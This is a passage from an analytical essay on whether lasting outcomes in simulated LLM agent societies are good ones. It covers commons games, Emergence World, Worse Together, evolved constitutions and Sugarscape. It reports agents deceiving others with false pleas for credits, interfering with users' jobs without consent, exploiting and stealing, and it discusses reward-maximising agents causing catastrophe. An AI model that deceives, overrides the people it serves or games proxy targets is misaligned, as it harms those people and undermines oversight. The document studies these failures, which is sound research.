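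Where a price-of-anarchy guarantee applies, evidence that a pattern is an equilibrium is also evidence about total welfare. But a pattern can last without being an equilibrium, as the pricing programs' high prices did, so an evaluator has to check directly whether any agent could gain by switching while the others don't.

Even under good conditions, a pattern's persistence is evidence only about the welfare of those whose reactions could have ended it. For example, a factory's survival may show that its customers are satisfied, but not that its neighbours are.

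## Does lasting show that an outcome is good? Simulated societies

In a simulation, unlike in colonial Peru, researchers can measure both how long a pattern lasts and how well the agents do under it, then run the same society again with one thing changed. Several recent simulations produced poor or unequal outcomes that lasted as long as the researchers observed them. One of them also gives some support to the more hopeful view that exploiters tend to destroy what they depend on.

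### Imitation in groups of four and 64

Willis and colleagues ran their imitation experiment on the public goods game, the game of paying to prevent a disaster, and the game with a shared stock that regrows. Three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) wrote thousands of strategies in advance, first in English and then as code. Whenever one of the 512 users switched to a different model or attitude, that user's assistant drew a new strategy from the matching set. Each run lasted 2,000 generations, and the figures below are averages over the last 100 generations of 100 runs.

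| Game | Welfare efficiency, groups of 4 | Selfish users, groups of 4 | Welfare efficiency, groups of 64 | Selfish users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 0.65 | 60% | 0.04 | 89% |
| Disaster prevention | 0.57 | 82% | 0.23 | 91% |
| Shared stock | 0.91 | 44% | 0.15 | 81% |

The large groups' score of 0.23 in the disaster game is no better than the roughly 0.24 that 64 players would get if they all refused to pay. Refusing still scores above zero because the worst possible total comes when a group falls one payment short.

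These low points lasted. Random changes replaced about one attitude in 400 every generation, so public-spirited users kept reappearing, but they never took over. The pressure to imitate more successful peers was also quite weak. A user who compared payoffs with an equally successful peer copied that peer half the time. If the peer's payoff was higher by a tenth of the full scale, the chance rose only to 52.5%. Over hundreds of generations, such small advantages were still enough to determine which attitudes spread.

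Imitation favours assistants that do better than other assistants, whether or not they make their group better off. In the public goods game, groups of only selfish Gemini strategies still achieved good welfare, while groups with a selfish majority from GPT-5.4 Mini came close to the lowest possible total. Yet in groups of 64, 65% of users ended up with a selfish GPT assistant and only 16% with a selfish Gemini one. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, extortioners become less common because they keep meeting each other. This effect is small in groups of 64 because selfish and public-spirited assistants face nearly the same mix of players, and within any one group the player that contributes less earns more.

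Willis and colleagues repeated the simulations with 16 games per generation instead of four, and the results changed little. Stronger imitation generally reduced the share of public-spirited users. But stronger imitation raised welfare in groups of four that shared a resource, because more users switched to Gemini, whose selfish strategies preserve a small group's resource fairly well.

The model leaves out much that could help groups avoid bad outcomes. Its players have only two options, can't talk, and can't build reputations because they don't know who did what. Its users can see how well others are doing and switch freely. Willis and colleagues present the results as showing where imitation leads, not how soon real users would get there. Within those limits, the results are good evidence that copying success does not by itself remove bad outcomes from large groups.

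### Bosses and kings

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) adds a more powerful agent to a game much like GovSim. Four copies of one model share, for 12 rounds, a pool worth up to $120. Each agent can take up to $30 per round, in steps of $3. Whatever remains then doubles, up to the $120 limit. If less than $12 remains, the pool collapses permanently.

In the basic version, four equals choose at the same time. In the second, a "boss" chooses last, after seeing what the three workers took, but has the same limit of $30. In another, a "king" chooses last and can take everything left. In the harshest version, the king also tells the peasants the size of the pool beforehand, and can lie about it. Borah ran each version five times per model. The averages below cover the six models in the main results. Payoff equality is one minus the Gini coefficient.

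| Version | Runs that lasted 12 rounds | Payoff equality |
|---|---|---|
| Four equals | 90% | 0.99 |
| Boss | 47% | 0.95 |
| King | 23% | 0.89 |
| King who can lie | 13% | 0.79 |

Five other models fit the same general pattern. Across all 11, the pool tended to collapse sooner when the powerful agent took a larger share, with a correlation of −0.86. When Borah replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral names for two of the models, their behaviour barely changed, so they were probably responding to the rules rather than to a familiar story.

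This is the best simulated evidence that exploitation undermines itself. Suppose that half of all groups consist of equals and half have a king. At Borah's survival rates, the formula for learning from persistence gives a 79% chance that a group that has lasted 12 rounds consists of equals. If the other half have a boss instead, the chance is only 66%.

GPT-5 is the clearest exception. With a boss, its groups survived in all five runs and achieved what Borah calls full efficiency, meaning that the total catch reached the sustainable maximum. The boss took an average of 37% of what the workers left in the pool. For most of the game, the boss took about $30 per round and each worker took about $9. Suppose this went on for exactly 11 rounds and everyone took $30 in the last.

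| | Boss | Each worker |
|---|---|---|
| Taken from the pool | 360 | 129 |
| Payoff | 293 | 216 |

These figures give a total payoff of 942 and a payoff equality of 0.94, which match the published 942 and 0.938. In GPT-5's groups of equals, equality was 1.000 and each agent earned about 231. The boss therefore earned about 62 more than an agent in those groups, and each worker earned about 15 less. The workers had little choice, since the pool shrinks once the four agents together take more than $60 from it.

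The equality score of 0.94 is high largely because of the payoff formula. Each round, an agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of whatever remains in the pool, and the second part is the same for everyone. About 80% of a worker's payoff came from that shared part. If only what agents took counted, the score would be about 0.77.

With a king instead of a boss, GPT-5's groups collapsed after about four rounds on average, so the $30 limit is what allowed the unequal arrangement to last. Borah treats the limit as a safeguard for the commons, and it was one, since the workers earned far more than agents in the king's groups, who averaged only 46 each. But it follows that judging outcomes by whether they last mainly rules out exploiters that take too much too quickly. It doesn't rule out an exploiter that takes a steady share or can't take more.

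The king's groups were also slightly more equal than the boss's, at 0.952, because almost everyone did badly. GPT-5's peasants took more than a sustainable share in 64% of their turns, and in their explanations they often treated restraint as pointless when a king could take the rest. Exploitation that ends by destroying the resource therefore does little to help the people exploited, because they lose the resource too.

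Unlimited power did not always lead to collapse. GPT-4o's groups survived every run with a king. The king took a moderate amount for 11 rounds and then, in runs Borah describes in detail, about $75 in the last round. GPT-4o's payoff equality was 0.96. A group that lasts may therefore have no exploiter, a restrained one, or one that waits until the last round to take more.

Whether exploitation eventually fails because of the damage it does also depends on what the exploiter is taking. Borah's pool collapses quickly under overuse, but some customers can go on paying a high price for years. The workers also had no way to leave, talk to each other or punish the boss. If they could have, a boss that took half the catch might not have lasted 12 rounds, or might have had to offer them more.

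### Five towns over 15 days

Agents had far more freedom in Emergence World, an experiment by Emergence AI. Ten agents lived in a simulated town with over 40 locations and had more than 120 tools, which they could use to talk, trade, publish, vote, steal and set fire to buildings. They had to spend credits to keep up their energy and died if it ran out. A proposal became law if seven of the ten supported it. The company built five such towns with the same roles and rules. Four towns each used a different model for all their agents, and the fifth mixed the four models.

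Emergence AI scored the towns on eleven indicators:

- how many agents were alive at the end, and whether the town added any
- successful punches, thefts and arson attacks
- the share of votes in favour of proposals
- the share of buildings that at least three agents visited
- the share of standard tools that at least three agents used
- the number of public posts
- the number and variety of relationships that agents declared
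- the Gini coefficient of credits, and how much the agents gave each other
- new articles in the town's constitution
- deception and similar misconduct that involves no criminal tool
- new tools that the agents created

The crime totals for the Gemini, Grok and GPT-5-mini towns are from *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (Angelo, 2026). The other figures are from Emergence AI.

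| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | Mixed | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alive after 15 days | 10 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Crimes | 0 | 683 | 237 | 183 | 2 |
| Votes in favour | 98% | 55–85% | about 55% | few votes | no votes |
| Verified deceptions | 18 | 5 | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| New constitutional articles | 32 | 12 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Gini coefficient of credits | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.59 | – | – |

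The Claude and Gemini towns survived equally well, although one had no crimes and the other had 683. The GPT-5-mini town was nearly perfect if judged only by crime, but it died out after about a week because its agents neglected to keep themselves alive.

The Gemini and Grok towns had similar crime rates, but Gemini's agents all survived the 15 days while Grok's died out within four. Grok's agents committed 183 crimes in that time, or about 46 per day, and Gemini's agents committed about the same number per day. Crimes made up 5.3% of all actions in Gemini's town and 4.6% in Grok's. Good behaviour therefore does not explain why Gemini's agents survived.

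The Claude town's 98% approval rate is well above the 55–85% that Emergence AI considers healthy, but the way the town voted may partly explain this. A proposal passed automatically once its author and six others supported it, and the town averaged 5.7 votes per proposal. If the supporters voted first, three agents could have opposed every proposal without casting a recorded vote. The approval rate is therefore weak evidence either that the agents agreed or that they were failing to think for themselves.

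That town also had the most verified deception. Typically, an agent told others that it had run out of credits and would shut down unless they sent some, when the town's ledger showed that it had credits left. The count overstates the number of separate lies, because one false plea to five agents counts five times. Emergence AI estimates that all 29 suspicious claims it flagged in this town, including 11 from experiments that the agents had openly declared, came from about six episodes. Still, a town can have a problem with honesty even when its crime count is zero.

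The Gini coefficients cover only survivors, which is a familiar defect. In the mixed town, only three agents survived. If the seven dead agents were counted as having nothing, its coefficient would be about 0.88 instead of 0.59. The company sensibly leaves out the two extinct towns, but the worst failures therefore have no inequality score.

None of the eleven indicators measures how well the agents were doing while they were alive. The simulation rated each agent's four needs (energy, knowledge, influence and self-care) from 0 to 100, and an average of those ratings would have been closer to a measure of welfare than the number of buildings visited or posts published. Without a welfare measure, the experiment can show that survival and order do not always occur together, but not which of the surviving towns was better for its members.

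The figures describe one representative run per town. Emergence AI ran each setup several times and reports the same general outcome each time, with different numbers. It makes no statistical claim about which model is best, and it used the companies' cheaper models instead of their strongest ones. The difference between 0 and 683 crimes is unlikely to be a quirk of one run, but the difference between Gini coefficients of 0.48 and 0.51 easily could be.

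### Conventions that the members did not prefer

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents that agree on something and stick to it have settled on what most of them wanted. They used a version of the letter-naming game in which agents chose between two words. For each model, they worked out how likely it was to choose each word, both with no history and after every possible sequence of up to five encounters. They could then simulate very large groups without calling the model each time.

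Experiments with 24 agents per group, four models and 11 pairs of words produced three kinds of result. Some groups strengthened a preference that individual agents already had, some developed a strong preference when the individuals had none, and some settled on the word that their members had initially liked less. For example, a single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended towards "gay".

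This can happen because an agent's first choice and its reaction to other agents can favor different words. Suppose agents with no history choose word A 60% of the time, but hearing B once makes them switch to B much more readily than hearing A once makes them stay with A. The group may then end up with B, even though A started ahead.

Larger groups were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended with "African" was 60% with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and practically 100% with 1,000. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to around 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A large group that starts with no history nearly always moves towards the same word, whereas a large group in the stag hunt keeps whichever habit it starts with.

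If a hundred separate groups of 1,000 agents all adopted the same convention and kept it, their agreement would not be a hundred independent signs that it was the better one. Both words earned the agents exactly the same reward, and the groups agreed only because their members shared the same habits of response.

The results show that a stable consensus is weak evidence of what the agents would have chosen on their own. They can't show that groups end up worse off than their members would like, since neither word was better for any agent. A "preference" here is only the probability of producing one word before any interaction, and Flint and colleagues make no claim about which outcomes are desirable. They also tested only groups of identical models.

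### Agents that work for different people

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied situations closer to real work than these games. They wrote 77 scenarios in which several people share something scarce, such as a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a queue for software changes or a group order. They compared teams of agents, one for each person, with a single agent that coordinates for everyone. They tested up to five models in each setting, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol.

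Teams generally did worse than the coordinator, even when their agents could message each other. When 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget, teams of Opus 5 agents completed work worth 30% of the best possible plan with messages and 7% without, compared with 64% for the coordinator. Many agents in the largest teams did nothing. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted was 66% in teams of four and 10% in teams of 16, although the two sizes used different scenarios.

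The GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this kind of interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a measure of total output would have favoured the runs in which agents interfered.

The clinic shows how a stable schedule can be bad for urgent patients. Its calendar was full, so booking an urgent patient in time meant moving a routine appointment to a new slot. Opus 5's agents often left the routine appointment in place and booked the urgent patient for a later day. This accounted for 75% of the patients who missed their deadline when the important facts came in a single call, and 57% when the facts came in pieces. Checking only whether the existing schedule had survived would not have revealed the problem.

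The same agents could reach a better outcome. The success rate of Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5% to 95.3% when Paliskara and colleagues told them not to put off urgent patients, to act on information from relatives and to make the booking before ending a call. The coordinator without these instructions reached 84.3%. In the computing budget scenarios with four and eight users, Claude teams outperformed the coordinator when an extra agent led the others and ranked jobs by value.

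Each run covered something like a night of computing or a morning at the clinic, so there was no time for bad habits to die out. They probably wouldn't die out in longer runs either, because the budget resets and the clinic reopens whether or not the agents served people well. The habits would change only if someone compared the results with what was possible, and a user who sees just one agent's report has little basis for doing that.

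### Small groups, invented payoffs and copies of one model

A single bad outcome that lasts refutes the claim that whatever lasts is good. These studies are much less useful for estimating how often lasting outcomes are bad. For instance, all five of GPT-5's runs with a boss lasted, but that would still happen about one time in 20 if the true survival rate were only 55%. Borah also set the models to pick their most likely response each time, so the five runs may have been close to repeats of one another.

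In a simulation, lasting usually means lasting until the researchers stop. Twelve rounds with a boss or 15 days in a town may be too short for a slow failure or a slow recovery to appear. Some GovSim groups, for example, looked healthy at round 12 and later collapsed. The 2,000 generations of imitation are less open to this objection, but those users had no way to invent new institutions.

Results from small groups don't reliably hold for large ones. Groups of four imitating users got more than half of the available welfare in every game, while groups of 64 got less than a quarter. Groups of three GPT-4o agents chose between two words almost at random, while groups of 1,000 chose the same word almost every time. A company that tests five agents before deploying 5,000 may therefore not learn how the larger group will behave.

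A subtler problem is that invented payoffs can reward a group for leaving a resource unused. Under Borah's formula, a dollar in the pool is worth a quarter of a dollar to each of the four agents, while a dollar taken out is worth a third of a dollar to one of them. The group's total payoff is therefore highest, at 1,440, if nobody ever takes anything. But that group's efficiency would be 0, because efficiency compares the total catch with the sustainable maximum. The two measures also conflict in the results. With a boss, GPT-4o's groups had a higher total payoff than GPT-5's (1,083 compared with 942) but a lower efficiency (0.74 compared with 1). Which groups did better depends on what the pool is for, and someone has to decide that first.

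The rules of Emergence World also affected its crime figures. Every agent needed influence, and the instructions listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to gain it, then added that physical violence was criminal. One agent's role description told it to take what it could. The towns all had the same instructions, so the instructions can't explain why Claude's agents committed no crimes and Gemini's committed hundreds. But the totals would probably have been lower with different instructions, and they are a poor basis for predicting how often such agents would break rules at work.

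Conclusions are safer when they don't depend on how one adds up the payoffs, like the one about universal withholding in the public goods game. When GPT-5's king emptied the pool, the group's total payoff fell so far that the king would have earned less than an agent in a group of equals even if it had received the whole total. This finding assumes only that a higher payoff is better for the agent that receives it.

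Most of these groups also consisted of copies of one model, which tend to make the same mistake at the same time. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), groups choosing between roads received a shared warning. The agents kept avoiding the less crowded road, which left the group persistently worse off, while people used it. Of 240 human participants, 129 averaged less than 60 minutes, but no agent did. The paper attributes the persistent avoidance to identical models reacting to the same information.

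Giving the copies different information can help. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents left capacity unused even after sharing evidence that it existed. This happened with all five models tested. The researchers then gave agents random numbers, either one number for a whole group or a different one for each agent. With two of the models, agents chose each service about equally often in both cases, but the groups' results differed markedly. A bad outcome that lasts among copies may therefore disappear in a group with more varied members or inputs.

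Mixing models can make agents behave better or worse. Grok's agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed town. After a neighbour burned down its home, one Claude agent in the mixed town threatened the neighbour and stole from it twice. Claude's agents had committed no crimes in their own town, so their record there depended partly on which agents they lived with.

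## What happens when survival, stability or equality is the target

Borah and Emergence AI recorded how long their groups lasted, but nobody chose the agents or rules to make the groups last. A developer could easily do so by keeping whichever model, instructions or training run produces the groups that survive most often. A high survival score would then be much weaker evidence that a group is doing well, because it is often easier to make a group last than to make it do well.

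### Measuring and maximising

Four of the five simple GovSim policies fit the idea that a group that preserves its lake also catches more fish. But a reward for survival alone does not discourage the fifth, in which each agent takes just 1 ton. Under that reward, a small risk is enough to make the fifth policy the better choice, and catching nothing would be safer still. Suppose a storm occasionally kills 50 tons of fish just after the harvest. A group that takes 10 tons per agent then loses its whole stock, while a group that takes 1 ton per agent keeps 45 tons, which regrow to 90.

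This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states more exactly that the policy with the highest expected measure may not do best on the goal, even if the measure and the goal rose together under the conditions observed. The paper adds that some measures remain useful as targets, and that stronger optimisation does not always make the outcome worse.

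*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats a group's score as its true value plus an error. Picking the top scorers remains useful if extremely high scores mostly come from extremely good groups. If they mostly come from extreme errors, picking the top scorers achieves nothing, and in the worst cases it lowers the true value.

The risk of maximising an imperfect target also depends on how capable the agent is. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes a model in which a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe by maximising an imperfect reward, unless the reward's description is astronomically long. An agent with limited enough abilities can improve on the status quo with such a reward. A survival score that helps a developer choose between four prompts may therefore be a bad objective for a system that can expel members or shut down their work.

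### An orchard that recovered because agents were missing

An early experiment shows how a group can preserve a resource by reducing the number of members who use it. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) trained 12 agents by trial and error to gather apples. As in Harvest, apples regrew only near other apples, so an area the agents had stripped stayed bare until the next episode. Agents could also fire a beam that removed another agent from the game for 25 steps. Using the beam did not directly change any agent's score.

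Perolat and colleagues argued that no single number could describe such a group, so they used four:

- efficiency, the group's total reward per step
- equality, one minus the Gini coefficient of the agents' rewards
- sustainability, the average time step at which agents collected their rewards
- peace, the average number of agents in play, as opposed to sitting out after a hit

For about the first 900 episodes, the agents harvested poorly and apples stayed plentiful. Then they became so good at harvesting that they emptied the orchard about halfway through each episode. At the low point, they gathered less than half as many apples as they had at the start, when they moved at random. The harvest began to recover around episode 1,500 and eventually rose slightly above its original level.

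The recovery came with more fighting. When apples were scarce, agents learned to hit rivals with the beam and take the apples those rivals would have taken. They gradually began to do this when apples were plentiful too. If each agent is hit once every 100 steps, three of the 12 are absent at any given time, and the orchard has to support only nine. When the researchers disabled the beam, agents often ran out of apples before the end of an episode.

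The beam also let agents keep others out of an area. In a version where only one agent had it, that agent guarded a small territory, harvested it sustainably and did better than the other 11, who depleted most of the rest of the map. When everyone had the beam, rewards were less equal on maps whose walls made territories easy to defend. On one of these maps, where one territory was more fertile than the rest, the first agent to learn to exclude others kept its advantage.

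Each agent was trying to collect apples for itself, and the group ended up with more of them. The experiment therefore shows how removing agents can relieve pressure on a shared resource, but it didn't test sustainability as a target because no agent was rewarded for it. Some of the four measures would clearly fail as targets, though. A group that harvests steadily for 1,000 steps scores about 500 for sustainability, but it would score 1,000 if each agent took only one apple, on the last step. Peace was high while the agents were destroying the orchard, because they had learned not to use the beam.

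### Four ways to last without serving the members

Removing members is one of several shortcuts to a good score for survival or stability. The evidence for them varies a lot.

| How the group lasts | Why the score rises | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It removes members | Those who remain need less | Observed |
| It suppresses activity | A resource that nobody uses rarely runs out | Observed |
| It protects a ruler | Nobody can overturn the ruler's decisions | Observed only where researchers appointed the ruler |
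| It blocks change | Reform looks like a failure to recover from a disturbance | Argued |

"Observed" here means that some groups with good scores got them in this way. It doesn't mean that anyone trained them to.

The clearest cases of removal come from Rehm's fishery when fish were scarce. A full lake yielded 28 tons a round in the long run, enough to feed four agents at 7 tons each, so a group of five had to lose only one member. Yet of 118 proposals that would have removed named agents at once, 91 would have removed two or more. The only one of those 91 to pass removed four of the five agents, including its author. That group was the only one under ordinary majority rule to last all 12 rounds without starvation.

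Giving the group a treasury of 100 units at the start raised the share of such successes to 27.5%, the same as extended reasoning did. All 11 successful groups with extended reasoning had removed members, while ten of the 11 with a treasury kept all five. Among all the groups that reached the last round, whether or not anyone starved, an average of 2.2 agents remained with extended reasoning and 4.3 with a treasury. A developer who compared only the success rates would think the two arrangements equally good. Removing one agent may be defensible when a lake can feed only four, but the groups with extended reasoning often removed more than one.

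Suppressed activity is harder to notice because nobody gets hurt. With plenty of fish, Rehm's GPT-5.4 Mini groups all survived without losing a member, shared their catch equally and never overfished. But they caught exactly 70% of what the lake could sustain, just enough to keep all five agents alive. Groups of Qwen 3.5 122B agents that made their own laws also kept everyone alive, and they caught 100%. Curvo and colleagues report that groups running Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B and DeepSeek-V3 all had perfect survival rates but caught 55%, 62% and 100% of the maximum. There were no storms in these lakes to make leaving some fish uncaught a sensible precaution.

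Evidence on whether a ruler helps a group survive is mixed. Rehm let one agent make the laws alone, and the program prevented anyone from removing that agent. Under such a dictator, all five Qwen 3.5 122B groups lasted 12 rounds, four of them without starvation, though on average only 1.8 agents were left. Under majority rule, three of five lasted and none avoided starvation. Anyone selecting for group survival would choose dictatorship for that model. But the two GPT models' groups never lasted under a dictator, and in Borah's commons a king usually made collapse come sooner. None of these groups appointed its own ruler, so the idea that a group optimised for survival would appoint one is a guess.

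The argument that rewarding stability could block change is purely theoretical. If a developer rewards a group for returning to its usual behaviour after a disturbance, the group scores better when votes to change the rules fail, because such votes are also departures from usual behaviour. Punishment of the kind that Boyd and Richerson modelled could make these votes fail. A developer can avoid the problem by not counting changes that the members have properly approved as departures, but this requires deciding in advance what proper approval is.

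### When each agent tries to keep itself going

When each agent aims for its own persistence, the group may still not persist. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of a model each run a household with solar panels. They instructed each copy to maintain its own electricity service throughout the run. Each household needed 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night and had 7.25 kWh to spare from the day, so together they were 11 kWh short each night. The households could draw on a shared reserve, reduce their flexible demand, or fall back on the public grid.

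The reserve held up to 60 kWh and started half full, the level at which it regrew fastest. The researchers varied only how fast it regrew. When it could replace 11 kWh or more per round, groups of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 agents kept it close to or above half full. When it could replace at most 9.17 kWh, 29 of 30 groups had nearly emptied it by the end of the 24 rounds. Early in the run, the agents' requests averaged 1.21 times the most that the reserve could replace. Between 93% and 99% of the grid electricity was used in the last 12 rounds.

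Only a small sacrifice was necessary, since the shortfall of 1.83 kWh per round was less than 5% of what the four households used at night. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that a planner acting for all four would have kept the reserve healthy, and that four selfish households would have too if they valued each round's service at 95% of the previous round's. At 90%, they would have drained the reserve much as the models did.

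Selfishness alone therefore does not explain the failure. The agents may have given too little weight to the future, misunderstood how the reserve regrows, or failed to coordinate, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The agents could not talk to each other or see what the others had taken. Increasing the models' reasoning effort fixed most of the problem for Gemini but did not help GPT or Grok.

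A target for the reserve level would not be a good replacement, because households could meet it by buying all their power from the grid and never drawing on the reserve. The researchers sensibly report grid use alongside the reserve level.

### A stability score for six agents

*Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of stability as a target. It placed six LLM agents on a small grid in two teams of three. One team collected wood for a shelter, and the other collected stone and gems for a market. Every ten turns, an "Overseer" eliminated the agent that had contributed least, so four of the six were gone by the end of turn 40 regardless of how the agents behaved. Agents could also attack and rob each other.

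Each group followed a "constitution", a short list of written rules. A language model repeatedly rewrote these rules over 30 rounds of search, and the search favoured versions with a high "Societal Stability Score":

score = 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict, or 0 if this is negative.

Productivity is the average completion of the two projects, survival is the share of the six agents alive at the end, and conflict is the number of attacks and thefts divided by ten, capped at 1. Kumar and colleagues compared the winning rules with three other sets.

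| Rules | Productivity | Survival | Conflict | Score | Actions spent on messages and gifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage and hoard | 26% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 10.2% |
| Be helpful, harmless and honest | 30% | 33% | 0% | 0.249 | 62.2% |
| Written by Claude 4.5 Opus | 51% | 33% | 9% | 0.332 | 54.7% |
| Evolved | 91% | 33% | 0% | 0.556 | 0.9% |

The winning score is 0.456 for productivity plus 0.100 for survival, with nothing deducted for conflict. Since the Overseer leaves at most two agents alive, the survival term cannot exceed 0.1, and the highest possible score is 0.6. Three of the four sets of rules got the full 0.1, so for them the "stability" score was in effect a productivity score with a small penalty for violence.

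It worked well as a productivity score. Agents under the evolved rules did about three times as much as those told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and they did not attack anyone. The most important rule was to deposit any needed resource at once. The other agents often spent their turns announcing where they were heading while they still had wood to deliver. Kumar and colleagues argue plausibly that agents who all follow the same specific rules can predict each other and have less need to talk.

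The reported productivity of 91% is harder to accept. Under the published rules, an agent gathers one unit per turn, and eliminations leave the six agents only 180 turns in total. They could therefore gather at most 180 of the 300 units the two projects need. The program can't have worked quite as described, but the ranking may well be right, because all four sets of rules presumably ran in the same program.

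The researchers define success as finishing both projects with at least one member of each team alive, but the scoring formula ignores which team the survivors belong to and gives no special credit for finishing. The ten runs under the evolved rules scored between 0.550 and 0.570, which corresponds to 90% to 94% completion, so none of them met the definition.

The score also leaves out how the agents are treated. A group that loses four members gets the maximum for survival, because the score treats the Overseer as a given. After ten acts of aggression, further ones don't lower the score. Once the total would be negative, as it was for the agents told to sabotage each other, more harm of any kind doesn't change the score.

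The formula doesn't include messages or gifts, so every turn spent on them counts as lost. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites a proof by Wang and Huang that an agent optimising a limited set of measures must under-invest in any quality those measures omit. The harm from silence depends on what messages would have achieved. In this game they achieved little, and agents under the evolved rules still reported rich deposits of stone. Communication was more useful in GovSim, where it reduced overuse.

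Agents that rarely talk may also have trouble warning each other when a rule stops working. Kumar and colleagues did not test this, or whether the rules work in other settings. The evolved rules that Niranjani, Kumar and Tan tested coped badly with such a change. An easy test would be to rerun the six-agent game with a project that becomes harmful halfway through and see which agents stop building it.

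### Three targets in Sugarscape

Targets other than survival and stability can also be bad. In *Environmental policy in the context of complex systems*, Munson, Dey and Mak (2026) optimised three goals, one at a time, in the same simulated society. They used Sugarscape, a well-known model from the 1990s in which simple rule-following agents roam a grid, gather sugar and spice, trade them, and die if they run out of either. In their version, harvesting and eating sugar causes pollution, which makes agents worse off.

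Each run began with 200 agents and lasted 500 steps. A search program could adjust a tax on sugar trades, a tax on eating sugar, which agents got back as spice, and a pollution limit above which nobody could harvest sugar on a square. It tried about 100 combinations for each goal and averaged 150 runs of each combination.

| Target | Average welfare | Agents alive at the end | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
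| Survival | 49.1 | 13% | 0.39 |
| Average welfare | 93.2 | 8% | 0.32 |
| Equality | 31.5 | 1% | 0.16 |

The policy chosen for each target did best on that target's measure. The survival target still left only about 26 of the 200 agents alive. Most agents died early under every tax on trade that Munson and colleagues examined, and the best policy for survival did only slightly better than no policy, so the other deaths can't be blamed on the target. The researchers suggest that the available policies were too weak to affect survival much.

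Targeting average welfare instead of survival nearly doubled average welfare, but about ten more agents died. Deaths can raise an average by removing agents who were doing badly, though that does not fully explain the increase here. If the averages cover only living agents and the dead count as zero, total welfare was also higher, at about 1,490 under the welfare target and 1,280 under the survival target. The survival target has the better total only if each death counts as a loss of more than about 20 units in itself. Someone who would not accept ten more deaths for that gain has a reason to set a minimum survival rate before maximising welfare.

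The equality target produced by far the worst outcome. About two agents survived, and they were worse off on average than the survivors under either of the other targets. The target looks successful only because Munson and colleagues calculated the Gini coefficient among survivors, so a run with a single survivor would have a perfect coefficient of 0. If the calculation includes all 200 original agents and treats the dead as having nothing, the society that looked most equal is the least equal of the three, with a coefficient of about 0.99, compared with 0.95 under the welfare target and 0.92 under the survival target.

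Munson and colleagues warn against taking the link between deaths and equality at face value in such a simplified model, and they recommend methods that balance several goals. But the equality result still illustrates a general risk of optimisation, because the search chose a pollution limit of 6, the strictest it was allowed. The researchers had set that bound after noticing that limits much stricter than 6 killed every agent in most runs.

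## One score, a minimum standard or several separate measures

In Munson and colleagues' simulation, different policies were best for survival, welfare and equality, so an evaluator who cares about all three needs a way to combine them.

Suppose a developer can set up a society of ten agents in one of three ways. In society A, all ten live and get a payoff of 4 each. In B, all ten live, but one gets 91 and the other nine get 1 each. In C, two die and the other eight get 12 each. Assume that payoffs measure how well each agent fares, that the choice affects nobody outside the society, and that the dead count as having 0.

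| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Total | 40 | 100 | 96 |
| Minimum | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| Sen's measure | 4 | 1.9 | 7.7 |

A and B score the same on survival. B has the highest total payoff, A has the highest minimum, and C scores highest on Sen's measure (the average payoff times one minus the Gini coefficient).

### A weighted sum

One option is a composite score, which combines several measures into a single number using chosen weights. For example, the score could combine the share of agents who survive, the total divided by 100 (the largest of the three totals), and one minus the Gini coefficient. All three measures run from 0 to 1.

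| Weights on survival, total and equality | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 40%, 50%, 10% | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

Each society wins under one of these sets of weights, and none of the sets is absurd.

The best argument for a weighted sum is that it makes the trade-offs explicit. With equal weights, a death lowers the score as much as losing 10 units of total payoff, on top of its effects on total payoff and equality. If survival gets half of all the weight, a death counts as much as losing 20. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide for people who rank countries, points out that people usually think of weights as measures of importance, but in a sum they work as rates of exchange. Someone who gives survival twice the weight of total payoff may not notice that they have treated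 one death as equal to a loss of 20 units.

The main weakness is that a gain on one measure can make up for a serious loss on another. A less obvious problem is that, because of rescaling, adding a society to the comparison can change how the others rank. Suppose the developer also considers society D, in which one agent has 200 and the other nine are dead. The largest total is now 200, so every other society's total counts for half as much as before. With equal weights, A falls from 0.80 to 0.73 and C from 0.85 to 0.69, so A overtakes C, although nothing about either has changed. D comes last, with 0.40. The developer can avoid this problem by fixing the scale in advance, for example by using the best total that the rules allow.

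### GovSim's five measures in one number

*Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* merges the five GovSim measures into the score

S = (2m + 2q + R + e + 2o) ÷ 8,

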